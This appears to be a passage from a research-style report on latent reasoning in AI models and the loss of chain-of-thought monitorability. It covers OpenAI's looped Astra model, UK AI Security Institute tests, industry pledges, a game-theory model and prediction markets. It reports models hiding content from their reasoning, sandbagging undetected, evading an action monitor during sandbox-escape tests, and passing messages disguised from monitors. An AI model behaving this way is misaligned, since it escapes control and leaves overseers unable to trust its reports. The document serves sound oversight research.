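| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The pattern of gains partly fits. Astra gained most on tasks with several dependent steps and little on school exams and crosswords. But it also gained 25 points on GPQA Diamond, which needs a lot of knowledge, and only six on sudoku, which needs many steps. Scores that were already high had less room to rise. A larger or better-trained model without loops might show a similar pattern.

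Extra depth could in principle account for a large share of the jump. In experiments with open-weight models, Ward and colleagues found that a model needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about 6.2, from three minutes to 19. If a repeated layer were worth only 38% of a new one, the horizon would rise to about seven minutes. These figures are very rough. The researchers have little confidence in the 1.3 because deeper models usually also have more parameters and more training. Astra may also not be twice as deep as GPT-5.5. Still, the figures show that "within a factor of two" is compatible with a substantial effect on hidden reasoning.

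OpenAI could test this directly by training smaller versions of Astra with and without loops, then comparing how they perform without a CoT. If Astra itself can run with fewer loops, testing it that way would give a quicker answer, but outsiders can't run either test.

### OpenAI's November study

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which weakens the company's earlier claim about architecture. The paper measured how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models each affect two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a CoT, and how well it can control its CoT.

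| Proxy | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Ability without a CoT | Lower perplexity after pretraining; some architectural changes |
| Control over the CoT | Reinforcement learning and model-generated data, in some cases |

Both proxies describe what a model could do to avoid being monitored. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can censor its CoT may have no reason to. The researchers call both proxies imperfect, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as developers scale up to more intelligent systems.

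The finding about perplexity is a problem for every developer, because pretraining directly aims to lower perplexity. If lower perplexity also improves a model's ability to reason without writing, developers will lose some monitorability even if they reject latent reasoning. The finding about architecture is more relevant to adoption. In September, Pachocki had attributed the negative trend to "reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Two months later, he and his colleagues listed architectural changes among the things that improve reasoning without a CoT. Both statements can be true if pretraining accounts for most of the effect and looping adds a little more, but the study's summary mentions only "some architectural changes" and does not give their share of the effect.

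draganover tried to separate the two effects and concluded that architectural improvements can raise no-CoT ability beyond what perplexity predicts. The method was to draw a line through earlier models' perplexity and no-CoT scores, then see where Astra fell. OpenAI had included Astra when it fitted its own line, which pulls the line towards Astra and makes the model look more typical. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, leaving Astra out put it about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra was about eight above on another. A standard deviation here is the typical distance of earlier models from the line, so ordinary variation is a poor explanation for either result.

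This is the best public evidence that something besides better pretraining increased Astra's ability to reason silently. Looping is an obvious candidate, since the models that stand out are those reported or suspected to use it. But a line fitted to a few models can understate normal variation, and OpenAI may have changed its post-training and data in the same generation. Contaminated test problems would also raise the new models' scores. A comparison between model generations cannot separate these causes, however far the new models lie from the line.

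### The UK institute's December report

The UK AI Security Institute's later work compares Astra with models from other developers. In May 2026 the Institute warned that several foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Institute's pre-release tests showed many of these foundations weakening, some faster than expected.

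The Institute measured reasoning without a CoT by giving models mathematics problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Astra could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. This is nearly a sevenfold increase, although both times are estimates of difficulty, not records of how long students took. The 40-minute figure isn't directly comparable with Redwood's, because strong competition students work faster than most people and Redwood's tests cover other subjects besides mathematics.

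Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their CoT when instructed to, but they still struggled to do so throughout reasoning tens of thousands of words long. On long tasks, a monitor that reads the whole CoT therefore still has a good chance of finding some of that content. That chance would shrink if looping or better training allowed models to do the same tasks with much less text. The report gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

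The third set of tests suggests that the problem extends beyond OpenAI and looped models. The Institute asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unidentified developer's model, code-named DERWENT. Mythos refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions.

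The monitor in this test saw no reasoning, so the rise cannot be due to a less readable CoT. The rise shows that monitoring actions has also become less reliable, which makes it riskier for a developer to give up the CoT and rely on actions alone. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one frontier model review both the actions and the reasoning text of another. According to 凤凰网, the Institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

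The evidence from Astra could push other developers toward latent reasoning or away from it. If capable models reveal less in their CoT whatever their architecture, a developer loses less by adding a few loops, and eventually by moving to level 2. If looping makes the CoT reveal even less, each extra loop weakens the monitoring that OpenAI is now spending heavily to protect. Astra's release has shown that a developer can deploy bounded looping and keep a written CoT that its monitors can use, but it hasn't shown this for a model that can reason at length without writing its reasoning down.

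## Statements and rules: how firm the preference for readable reasoning is

Researchers at several leading developers argued publicly for readable reasoning long before OpenAI released Astra, but their statements did not prevent bounded looping (level 1). Whether those statements would prevent long opaque recurrence (level 2) or replacement of the CoT (level 3) depends on how far each one commits a company and what a company could gain by moving first.

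### The 2025 joint paper

The best-known statement is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from July 2025. Of its 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI (including Pachocki) and five at Anthropic. The paper gives two reasons why monitoring can work. On hard tasks, ordinary transformers need to write out their reasoning. On easier tasks, models tend to write it out even when they don't need to. The need is more dependable, because training can change a tendency more easily than a limit built into the design. Latent reasoning would remove that limit, and the paper cites Coconut and Huginn as examples.

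The researchers asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. On architecture, they suggested only that developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a design that lacks a monitorable CoT, and that they document the decision in the system card if they deploy the model. A company could do this however much latent reasoning it adopted, since it would only have to discuss the decision and describe it briefly.

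The paper also warns that a firm promise to preserve the CoT in its present form could do harm. It could rule out directly supervising a model's reasoning, which might make the model much safer but its CoT less revealing. A note on the first page says that the authors speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers.

OpenAI followed part of this advice with Astra. It published monitorability results that reflected badly on the model, but the public learned about the loops from a news report. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the request about architecture didn't apply, because monitors can still use Astra's CoT. It could not make that argument for a level 3 model. For a level 2 model, the argument would depend on how much of the useful reasoning still appeared in the text.

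### Opinions inside the companies

In the November 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) called a move to architectures that reason in latent space "probably most worrying" among the threats to monitoring. Tomek Korbak was a lead author of the joint paper while at the UK AI Security Institute and later joined OpenAI. After the report about Astra, Korbak wrote that the day a frontier developer trained a large recurrent model would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era", and called for a joint commitment to prevent it. Korbak added that this day had not yet come, so the warning did not cover a model with a few loops.

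Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, set a similar limit. He was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth, but thought a gradual slide towards a large number of loops would be very bad. Both researchers accepted something like level 1 and objected to level 2.

Some of their colleagues disagree. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in September 2026 that legible reasoning had always been too fragile to support long-term safety, and that developers should not treat it as a principle. Employee opinion is therefore a poor guide to what a company would do if latent reasoning worked much better than reasoning in text.

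### What the companies have put in writing

OpenAI has the longest public record. In March 2025, its *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* described CoT monitoring as possibly "one of few tools" for overseeing superhuman models. In September 2026, Pachocki called it OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training carries over to new situations, while admitting that the company could rely on it less and less. His essay says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling if necessary, but it sets no limit on hidden computation.

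Pachocki also said that OpenAI hid the CoT of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users in 2024 mainly for the sake of monitoring. If customers could read the reasoning, he argued, the company would come under pressure to train it to look good, and it would then reveal less. Preventing distillation was a secondary reason. The decision is evidence of a real preference, but it also protected OpenAI's commercial interests, so it doesn't show how much the company would give up to keep reasoning readable.

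OpenAI went further in the system card for Astra, promising not to accept more loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises. The promise covers losses from any cause, including those a rule about architecture would miss, such as better pretraining. But OpenAI didn't say where the limit is or how it would measure it. Outsiders could check a promise that required, for example, a CoT monitor to catch 80% of a fixed set of sabotage attempts while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of innocent work. OpenAI also can't run such a test until it has trained at least part of the model, and by then it has a financial reason to interpret a borderline result generously.

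The closest thing to an industry standard is the *Issue Brief* (2026) published in January by the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need a CoT for serial reasoning until interpretability methods can provide similar insight. A level 1 model satisfies this because it still has to write on hard problems, but a model at level 2 or 3 would not. However, the Forum says other considerations may override its recommendations, and "all else equal" excludes the case that matters, in which latent reasoning is clearly better or cheaper. The Forum's example is a developer that gives up a slight gain in capability to avoid a much less legible CoT.

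Anthropic's published position is mainly about training. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic stated that it does not train its models against monitors that read the CoT, with two exceptions. It had used filters with access to the CoT on some training data taken from older models. A technical error had also let the code that scores a model see its CoT in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the risk report does not rely much on CoT monitorability, and concludes that preserving monitorability was not a top priority for the company.

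But part of Anthropic's safety case depends on how its models are built. The company has little confidence that any frontier model gives a full and accurate account of its reasoning. It makes a weaker claim about Mythos Preview, which is that the model is probably not doing sophisticated reasoning about a topic it doesn't legibly discuss in its CoT, because that reasoning would have to fit inside a single forward pass.

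Two tests support this. When Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so the exact wording probably contained no useful hidden information. Meaningless filler tokens such as "1 2 3" helped the model only a little, because computation spread across them has to be almost entirely parallel.

A level 2 model would undermine the claim, because it could carry hidden steps from one token to the next. Anthropic could still adopt such a design, but it would need a different argument that the model is safe.

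It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese developers have company positions on latent reasoning. Google DeepMind supplied more of the joint paper's authors than any other organisation, and its researchers created the measure of opaque serial depth. Korbak noted in 2025 that system cards from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to discuss monitorability. Meta had one author on the paper, and Coconut came largely from Meta researchers. No author came from xAI, now part of SpaceX, or from any Chinese developer. ByteDance and Boss Zhipin have both worked on looped models, but this doesn't show what they think of level 2. Authorship is weak evidence of a company's position, since Pachocki signed the paper and his company later added loops.

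### The EU reporting duty

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the joint paper's request for reporting on monitorability into a filing to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

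A filing could matter even without a limit. OpenAI answered the report about Astra with a social media post that left out the number of loops. A regulator can ask follow-up questions, and a misleading answer would probably carry more legal risk than a vague post. But a duty to report a loss of monitorability doesn't stop a developer from deploying the model that caused it.

The table sorts these texts from the weakest to the strongest.

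| Type | Text | What it asks or promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' opinion | *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, July 2025 | Consider monitorability and document the decision | Developers may go ahead |
| Company statement | OpenAI, March 2025 | Calls CoT monitoring possibly one of few tools for overseeing superhuman models | Contains no promise |
| Company statement | Anthropic, April 2026 | No training against CoT monitors, with two exceptions | Covers training, not architecture |
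| Industry recommendation | Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 | Prefer architectures that need a CoT | Other considerations can override it |
| Commitment with a condition | OpenAI's Astra system card, September 2026 | No further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" | The limit, and what would count as new evidence of alignment |
| Reporting duty | EU code of practice | Report on monitorability to the AI Office | Developers may still deploy the model |

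### Proposals for audits and a common limit

Since September 2026, company leaders and the White House have made several proposals that could turn these preferences into rules. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that his suggestion led to talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before deployment. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

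The White House has obtained more specific promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord in September, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

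The pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline, so the pledges are unlikely to affect any model released by 1 January 2027, but they could influence decisions later in 2027. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) makes a similar point about the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and several AI companies, welcoming it as a step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered.

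Others want requirements that companies can't drop. Pachocki called for widely mandated safety bars, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He then proposed five principles for US legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. The five don't include a limit on hidden reasoning, though an embedded evaluator would be well placed to see whether a company was building a level 2 model.

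It is less clear what auditors would check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute, and because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

This is a serious problem for any standard based on monitorability scores, but a much smaller one for a limit on architecture. An auditor with access to a model's code could count its loops and see whether hidden states pass from one token to the next, regardless of how the model behaves when it detects signs of a test.

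Korbak and other researchers at OpenAI have called for a shared commitment of this kind, though they have not published its terms. One option would be a cap on opaque serial depth, which a developer can calculate before training. For example, the cap could be 34,000, twice the highest figure Redwood found among open-weight CoT models. A 94-layer model with a depth of 7,708 per pass could loop its whole stack twice and stay well below that. If it passed hidden states from token to token, it would exceed the cap by the fifth token. Such a cap would therefore permit level 1 and rule out level 2. Auditors would have to calculate depth the same way for every company.

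Political and commercial pressures hinder any agreement. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. A limit on one technique would restrict companies less than a general slowdown, but the same pressures apply. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competitors that agreed not to use a cheaper technique might well face questions under competition law.

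### When restraint holds: a two-developer game

A simple game shows when developers might hold back without a binding rule. Suppose two developers each decide whether to release a level 2 model, and each starts with a business worth 10. The following numbers are invented:

- A developer that adopts gains 2 from having a better or cheaper model.
- If its rival holds back, it also takes 3 in business from that rival.
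- It loses m because it can no longer monitor its own models as well.
- Accidents and public distrust cost each developer 3 if one of them adopts, and 4 if both do.

A developer that adopts alone therefore gets 10 + 2 + 3 − m − 3 = 12 − m, and its rival gets 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. If both adopt, each gets 10 + 2 − m − 4 = 8 − m.

| One developer's result | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 |
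| It adopts and its rival holds back | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| It holds back and its rival adopts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both adopt | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Outcome | Both adopt | Depends on what each expects | Both hold back |

When monitoring is worth little (m = 1), a developer does better by adopting whatever its rival does. It gets 11 instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival adopts. Both developers therefore adopt and get 7 each, although each would have got 10 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they predict a race to the bottom. When monitoring is worth a lot (m = 5), holding back is always better, so no agreement is needed.

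In the middle case (m = 3), each developer does best by copying the other. If p is the probability that the rival adopts, adopting is worth 9 − 4p on average and holding back is worth 10 − 6p, so a developer should adopt if it thinks p is above 50%. A false rumour could therefore start a race that neither side wants. Pachocki's worry that confused reporting about Astra might set off such a race makes most sense in this case, because developers would adopt without any rumour if m were 1, and a rumour would not lead them to adopt if m were 5.

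The size of the benefit matters as much as the value of monitoring. If the direct gain from adopting rose from 2 to 4, both developers would adopt even at m = 3, and restraint at m = 5 would depend on trust. In the largest published test of the full-bandwidth transformer, the hidden path added about two points to the average score. Developers may be holding back partly because nobody has yet shown them a large gain. If so, their restraint is weak evidence of how they would react to one.

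Restraint can also survive in the first case (m = 1) if the game repeats with every new release and each developer adopts permanently once it discovers that the other has done so. Let δ be the weight a developer puts on each release compared with the one before, and k the number of releases it can make before its rival notices. Holding back is at least as good as adopting if:

10 ≥ 11 × (1 − δᵏ) + 7 × δᵏ

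This simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 0.25. With δ = 0.6, restraint holds if the rival notices within two releases (0.36) and fails if it takes three (0.22). A developer that expects an early lead to be decisive would use a lower δ, so the rival would have to notice sooner for restraint to hold. Secrecy about architecture therefore weakens restraint even between companies that would both prefer to maintain restraint. Rivals may learn of a new design before the public does, since staff move between companies and talk.

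Audits help by speeding up detection and making penalties possible. An expected penalty has the same effect as a higher m. If a developer faces a penalty of 6 when an auditor finds that it has adopted latent reasoning, then at m = 1 a detection rate above 17% is enough to sustain restraint between developers that trust each other. A rate above 50% makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. The voluntary pledges of December 2026 could provide detection but not penalties.

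American companies that agreed to a limit would still face Chinese competitors outside the agreement, and one large defector could be enough to change what everyone else expects. The danger is smaller while the leaders are months ahead and level 2 brings only a small gain.

### Do developers need monitoring for themselves?

One reason to expect restraint is that a developer can't safely run large numbers of agents if it can't tell what they are doing. In the game, this would mean a high m. OpenAI's plans to extend CoT monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face suggest that it values this monitoring highly. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning after the incidents of 2026, which shows that companies will sometimes accept slower progress for the sake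 of safety.

But m includes only the losses that fall on the developer. When agents attack another company's systems, much of the damage falls on the victim, and a developer will undervalue monitoring unless courts or regulators make it pay for that damage. A company could also use readable models for its riskiest internal work and sell a latent model for tasks such as translation or customer support. This would reduce its own loss, but if the latent model were a frontier model, selling it would still count as adoption.

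The harm from losing monitoring may also appear late. Going from one loop to two probably does little harm, and each step makes the next one easier because the training methods and serving software already exist. A careful developer would stop when the loss from another step exceeded the gain, but it would need to measure the loss accurately, which is harder when models can underperform on tests without being caught. An unspecified limit such as OpenAI's gives little help in deciding when to stop. The developer's own need for monitoring is therefore a good defence against a sudden move to level 3 but a poor one against a gradual move through level 2.

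Better substitutes would also weaken the argument. Pachocki hopes to combine CoT monitoring with monitors that read a model's internal activity. If such tools could check hidden reasoning as well as people and monitors now check text, the Frontier Model Forum's preference for a written CoT would, by its own terms, no longer apply, and a developer could adopt level 2 without giving up much oversight.

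### If the CoT is losing its value anyway

Astra's results suggest that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve, even without latent reasoning. A developer might conclude that readable reasoning is less worth protecting. The game predicts that this would make the developer more willing to adopt latent reasoning. If m falls from 3 to 2.5, it would adopt once it puts the chance of its rival adopting above 25%, instead of 50%. If m falls below 2, it would adopt whatever it expects its rival to do.

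The argument is weaker as a justification for adopting latent reasoning, because it treats two kinds of decline as one. First, models are getting better at controlling what they write, which erodes their tendency to reason openly. A limit on hidden depth doesn't stop this, but it preserves the need to write on long tasks, which matters more as the tendency weakens. Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview already relies on that need. Second, models are getting better at working without any text, so fewer tasks need writing. Only this second trend reduces what a depth limit can protect. So far it has reached maths problems far shorter than a long project. The UK AI Security Institute's estimates for Astra were about 30 minutes in September and 40 in December.

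Achiam's colleague Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, objected that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing is ready to replace it. Evidence is mixed on whether monitoring actions could replace monitoring the CoT. OpenAI reported that action-only monitors worked better on Astra than on earlier models. But in December tests that included other developers' models, the UK AI Security Institute found that some recent models got past such a monitor more often. Until action monitoring is reliable across models, even a partly readable CoT gives a developer a useful second check.

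OpenAI's promise in the Astra system card fits this view better than it fits Achiam's, because it makes no exception for a decline that OpenAI didn't cause. If the CoT became much less useful before OpenAI found another way to check alignment, the promise would require the company to reverse the decline or withhold the model, even if the model had no loops.

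## Forecasts: expert scenarios and prediction markets

Since 2025, forecasters have given dates and probabilities for a move to latent reasoning, but their questions describe different events. Some would be met by any leading model that reuses its layers before writing a token, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does if the September 2026 report about its loops is right. Others require hidden chains that can run to any length, or thinking that people can't follow. A model with a few loops and a readable chain of thought would meet neither requirement. The market prices predate the report about Astra.

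### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. In March 2027, thousands of copies of a model called Agent-2 work as researchers and help the company make several breakthroughs, including "neuralese recurrence and memory". The recurrence sends hidden states back to the model's early layers, as Coconut does. The memory replaces an agent's written notes with bundles of vectors. Some bundles last for one task, and others serve every agent in a company or occupation.

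This would be at least long opaque recurrence (level 2). It also comes close to replacement of the CoT (level 3), because OpenBrain's staff can no longer read their models' reasoning and have to ask for translations and summaries. But in the story OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-2 by May 2027, and it keeps the next model, Agent-3, in-house. The March date is therefore for an internal model, which would not count as deployed adoption at either level.

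*AI 2027* guessed that real developers had not yet adopted neuralese because the gain was small compared with the loss of parallel training, both in pretraining and in the part of post-training where a model imitates ready-made answers. It also guessed that the gains from adding neuralese in post-training were limited partly because post-training was such a small part of the training process. It expected better techniques and a larger share of post-training to make the trade-off much more favourable by April 2027.

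Both changes have partly happened. The full-bandwidth transformer largely avoids the loss of parallel training, and developers now spend much more on post-training. But the gain in that model's tests was small.

Astra's loops provide little evidence about whether this reasoning is right. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* asks why the change came only now, although researchers had studied looped transformers since 2023, and suggests that reinforcement learning may have grown enough to make recurrence worthwhile. But a looped model can process a whole passage in parallel, so it avoids the main drawback considered in the scenario.

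They also acknowledged that they could be wrong about the architecture. Models might learn artificial languages that are efficient but hard for people to interpret. Or developers might train chains of thought to look nice, which could teach AIs to pass each other messages that seem harmless to a monitor. Either would make models harder to monitor, even without latent reasoning. But the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, which would make the story "importantly different and more optimistic". The passage gives no probabilities for these outcomes.

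The March date also depends on how fast AI takes over research. In July 2025, the authors made their median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. If the breakthrough comes from automated researchers, a delay to them would delay neuralese too, unless human researchers achieve it first.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt predicted the opposite, that language models would still use a text-based CoT at the end of that year. Lunt gave no probability either. Astra still writes out its reasoning on hard problems, which is consistent with the prediction.

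### What each question counts

Most of the numerical forecasts come from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. A share in "yes" pays one unit if the event happens, so a price of 0.39 implies a 39% chance. Traders who think the chance is higher expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Whoever writes a question usually decides how it resolves.

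Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space...* has the broadest wording. On 19 April 2026, with 16 traders, its probabilities were 39% by 1 January 2027, 57% by 1 January 2028 and 65% by 1 January 2029. To count, a model must use its weights to produce a vector, then process that vector with the same weights at least once before writing any text. A model that mixes hidden and written reasoning can also count.

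The market's rules exclude work within a single forward pass, since every language model does that, and looping arguably falls under this exclusion. But when a user asked about Huginn's repeating block in November 2025, the market's creator replied after a quick look that it would probably count. By that reading, bounded looping (level 1) is enough, even with only two loops. All three dates should then resolve to "yes" because of Astra, provided the creator believes the report and judges that Astra was the best model on tests such as FrontierMath and GPQA. The evidence for the report is an anonymous source and a chief scientist who didn't deny it, which may or may not convince the creator.

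Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* is much closer to level 2. (SOTA stands for "state of the art".) It accompanied a paper on using CoT monitoring to argue that a model is safe. On 14 December 2025, seven traders had set these prices:

| Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 5% |
| 1 July 2026 | 22% |
| 1 January 2027 | 38% |
| 1 July 2027 | 50% |
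| 1 January 2028 | 54% |
| 1 January 2029 | 66% |

To qualify in this market, a model's architecture must let a hidden state pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a token, so a model that always runs two or three loops would not count. A full-bandwidth transformer would qualify even though it writes out a complete chain of thought, because the rules explicitly include a connection that feeds hidden states back while the model generates text.

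Astra probably fails this test, but the result could depend on how easily OpenAI could raise the number of loops, a question Greenblatt raises. If OpenAI can set the number as freely as Huginn's users can, the architecture allows an arbitrary number of loops, even if the company never uses more than two. The market could then resolve "yes" for a model that is only at level 1 in practice. A model also qualifies if a company is known to use it internally for real work, and it can be any of the three to five best models. The market's price should therefore be somewhat higher than the chance of a deployed level 2 model.

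Fabien Roger wrote the limit of 100,000 heavy operations for Manifold's market *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, which stood at 47% on 18 December 2025, with ten traders. Astra would count as using text by a wide margin, since a model the size of GPT-3 could run about 250 loops per token before reaching the limit.

The remaining 53% includes outcomes other than neuralese. An AI would also count against text if it used fewer than the million serial operations per answer that Roger requires, or if its tokens no longer made sense to any human reader. The question concerns the first publicly announced AI that speeds up AI progress thirtyfold, doing in 10 days what would take 300 days with people and 2020-level AI, and it has no deadline before 2100. A trader could therefore expect that system to arrive in 2035 and reason in vectors, and still think that no developer will adopt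 vector reasoning before 2030.

*AI 2027* inspired the question with the loosest definition, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"...*. The market runs to the end of 2030 and stood at 70% on 1 February 2026. It resolves "yes" if people can't follow the thinking of a model with millions of users, although the market's creator will probably defer to the blogger Scott Alexander if he gives an interpretation. An ordinary transformer would qualify if its CoT began as English and became unintelligible during further training, and a model that thinks in a mixture of images, video and text might also qualify. Astra's loops wouldn't make it qualify as long as people could still follow its CoT.

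The four Manifold questions would treat the same model differently:

| Would this count as a move away from readable text? | A few fixed loops, readable CoT | Hidden path beside a readable CoT | Long vector chains in place of a CoT | Ordinary model, unreadable CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent space, by date | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| At least one model with neuralese, by date | No | Yes | Yes | No |
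| Early transformative AI (outcome "not text") | No | Yes, past 100,000 operations | Yes, past 100,000 operations | Yes, if nobody can read it |
| Neuralese by the end of 2030 | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of placing bets, has a question more directly about deployment, *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025). On 15 November 2025, the estimate from 49 forecasters was 1 December 2027. "Neuralese recurrence" is *AI 2027*'s term. If the term has the same meaning here, neither Astra nor a model that stays inside a company qualifies.

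The estimate had moved later as more forecasters joined. In August 2025, the Metaculus median was 19 June 2027, based on 13 forecasters. The middle half of the distribution ran from 18 September 2026 to 11 September 2028, and forecasters gave a 10.2% chance of a release after the start of 2030. Linear interpolation between those points gives about 35% by 1 January 2027 and 61% by the end of that year. In the November estimate, the chance by the end of 2027 is only slightly above 50%.

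### Why the percentages can't be pooled

For 1 January 2027, the latent space market stood at 39% and the neuralese market at 38%. These similar prices are for different events, because only the latent space market would count a model with two loops. An average of the two would therefore not be the probability of any particular event.

Together, the two prices implied a low probability that a leading model would loop only a few times, yet *The Information* later reported such a model. Part of the explanation may be that the latent space market considers only the single best model, which lowers its price. The two prices are also four months apart. But many traders were probably thinking of "latent reasoning" in general rather than the exact rules.

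The report about Astra should have pushed these two prices in opposite directions. If the creator of the latent space market accepts Astra, the price for 1 January 2027 should be close to 100%. The neuralese market's price should be close to zero, because less than four weeks remain and nobody has identified a leading model that qualifies.

Some of the markets also had too few traders for their prices to mean much. On 30 October 2025, Manifold's *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* gave a 34% chance by 1 January 2027 and 59% by 1 January 2028. A day later, the companion market on whether at least one leading model would do so gave only 28% and 52% for the same dates. The chance that all leading models use neuralese can't be higher than the chance that at least one does. One person had traded in the first market and three in the second. Traders in an active market would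 have corrected the contradiction quickly, because they could have profited from it.

A few bets can move prices in such markets a long way. The chance of at least one model by January 2027 rose from 28% to 38% in six weeks, while four more traders joined. The market on neuralese by 2030 fell from 86% in early November 2025, according to Manifold, to 70% three months later, with only two more traders. No event in those months seems large enough to justify the drop.

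There is also no longer track record to show whether these traders are good at forecasting this subject. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason by 2026?* stood at 18%, and no frontier model was known to do so by January 2026. A year later, the successor market stood at 39%, and the event it covered may have happened within five months. Neither result shows much about the traders' skill, because events that good forecasters consider less likely than not should still happen often.

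### How forecasters reacted to Astra

Several people who had worked on *AI 2027* or followed it closely at first took the news as a sign that neuralese had arrived early. Hashim quotes a string of expletives from Daniel Kokotajlo, leader of the AI Futures Project. His colleague Thomas Larsen called the report very bad if true and an example of events moving faster than the scenario, which had neuralese starting in March 2027. Larsen had expected that powerful AI, if it came soon, would probably be misaligned but would leave plenty of evidence of this in its CoT, and latent reasoning would remove that evidence.

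Larsen and Kokotajlo both revised their views after Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth. Larsen called it "great news" and described the change as only a minor increase in opaque serial depth, but urged companies to go no further until they had much better alignment and interpretability tools. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low "for now", but still saw something of a race to the bottom on monitorability and asked him to work on an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications.

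Neither published a new probability or date for neuralese. Their revisions make sense given the difference between the levels. Larsen first compared Astra with a scenario about level 2 or 3, but Pachocki's statement then indicated that the model was at level 1. Astra has therefore neither fulfilled the March 2027 forecast early nor refuted it.

At least one researcher, posting as xuan, judged the architecture correctly before Pachocki spoke. The researcher argued that people were overreacting, because looped transformers allow only a little more work in each forward pass. Changing xuan's mind would have taken something like 100 passes' worth of computation per token, which was unlikely because such a model would be hard to train. This prediction, based on engineering constraints, did better than predictions based on what companies might want to do.

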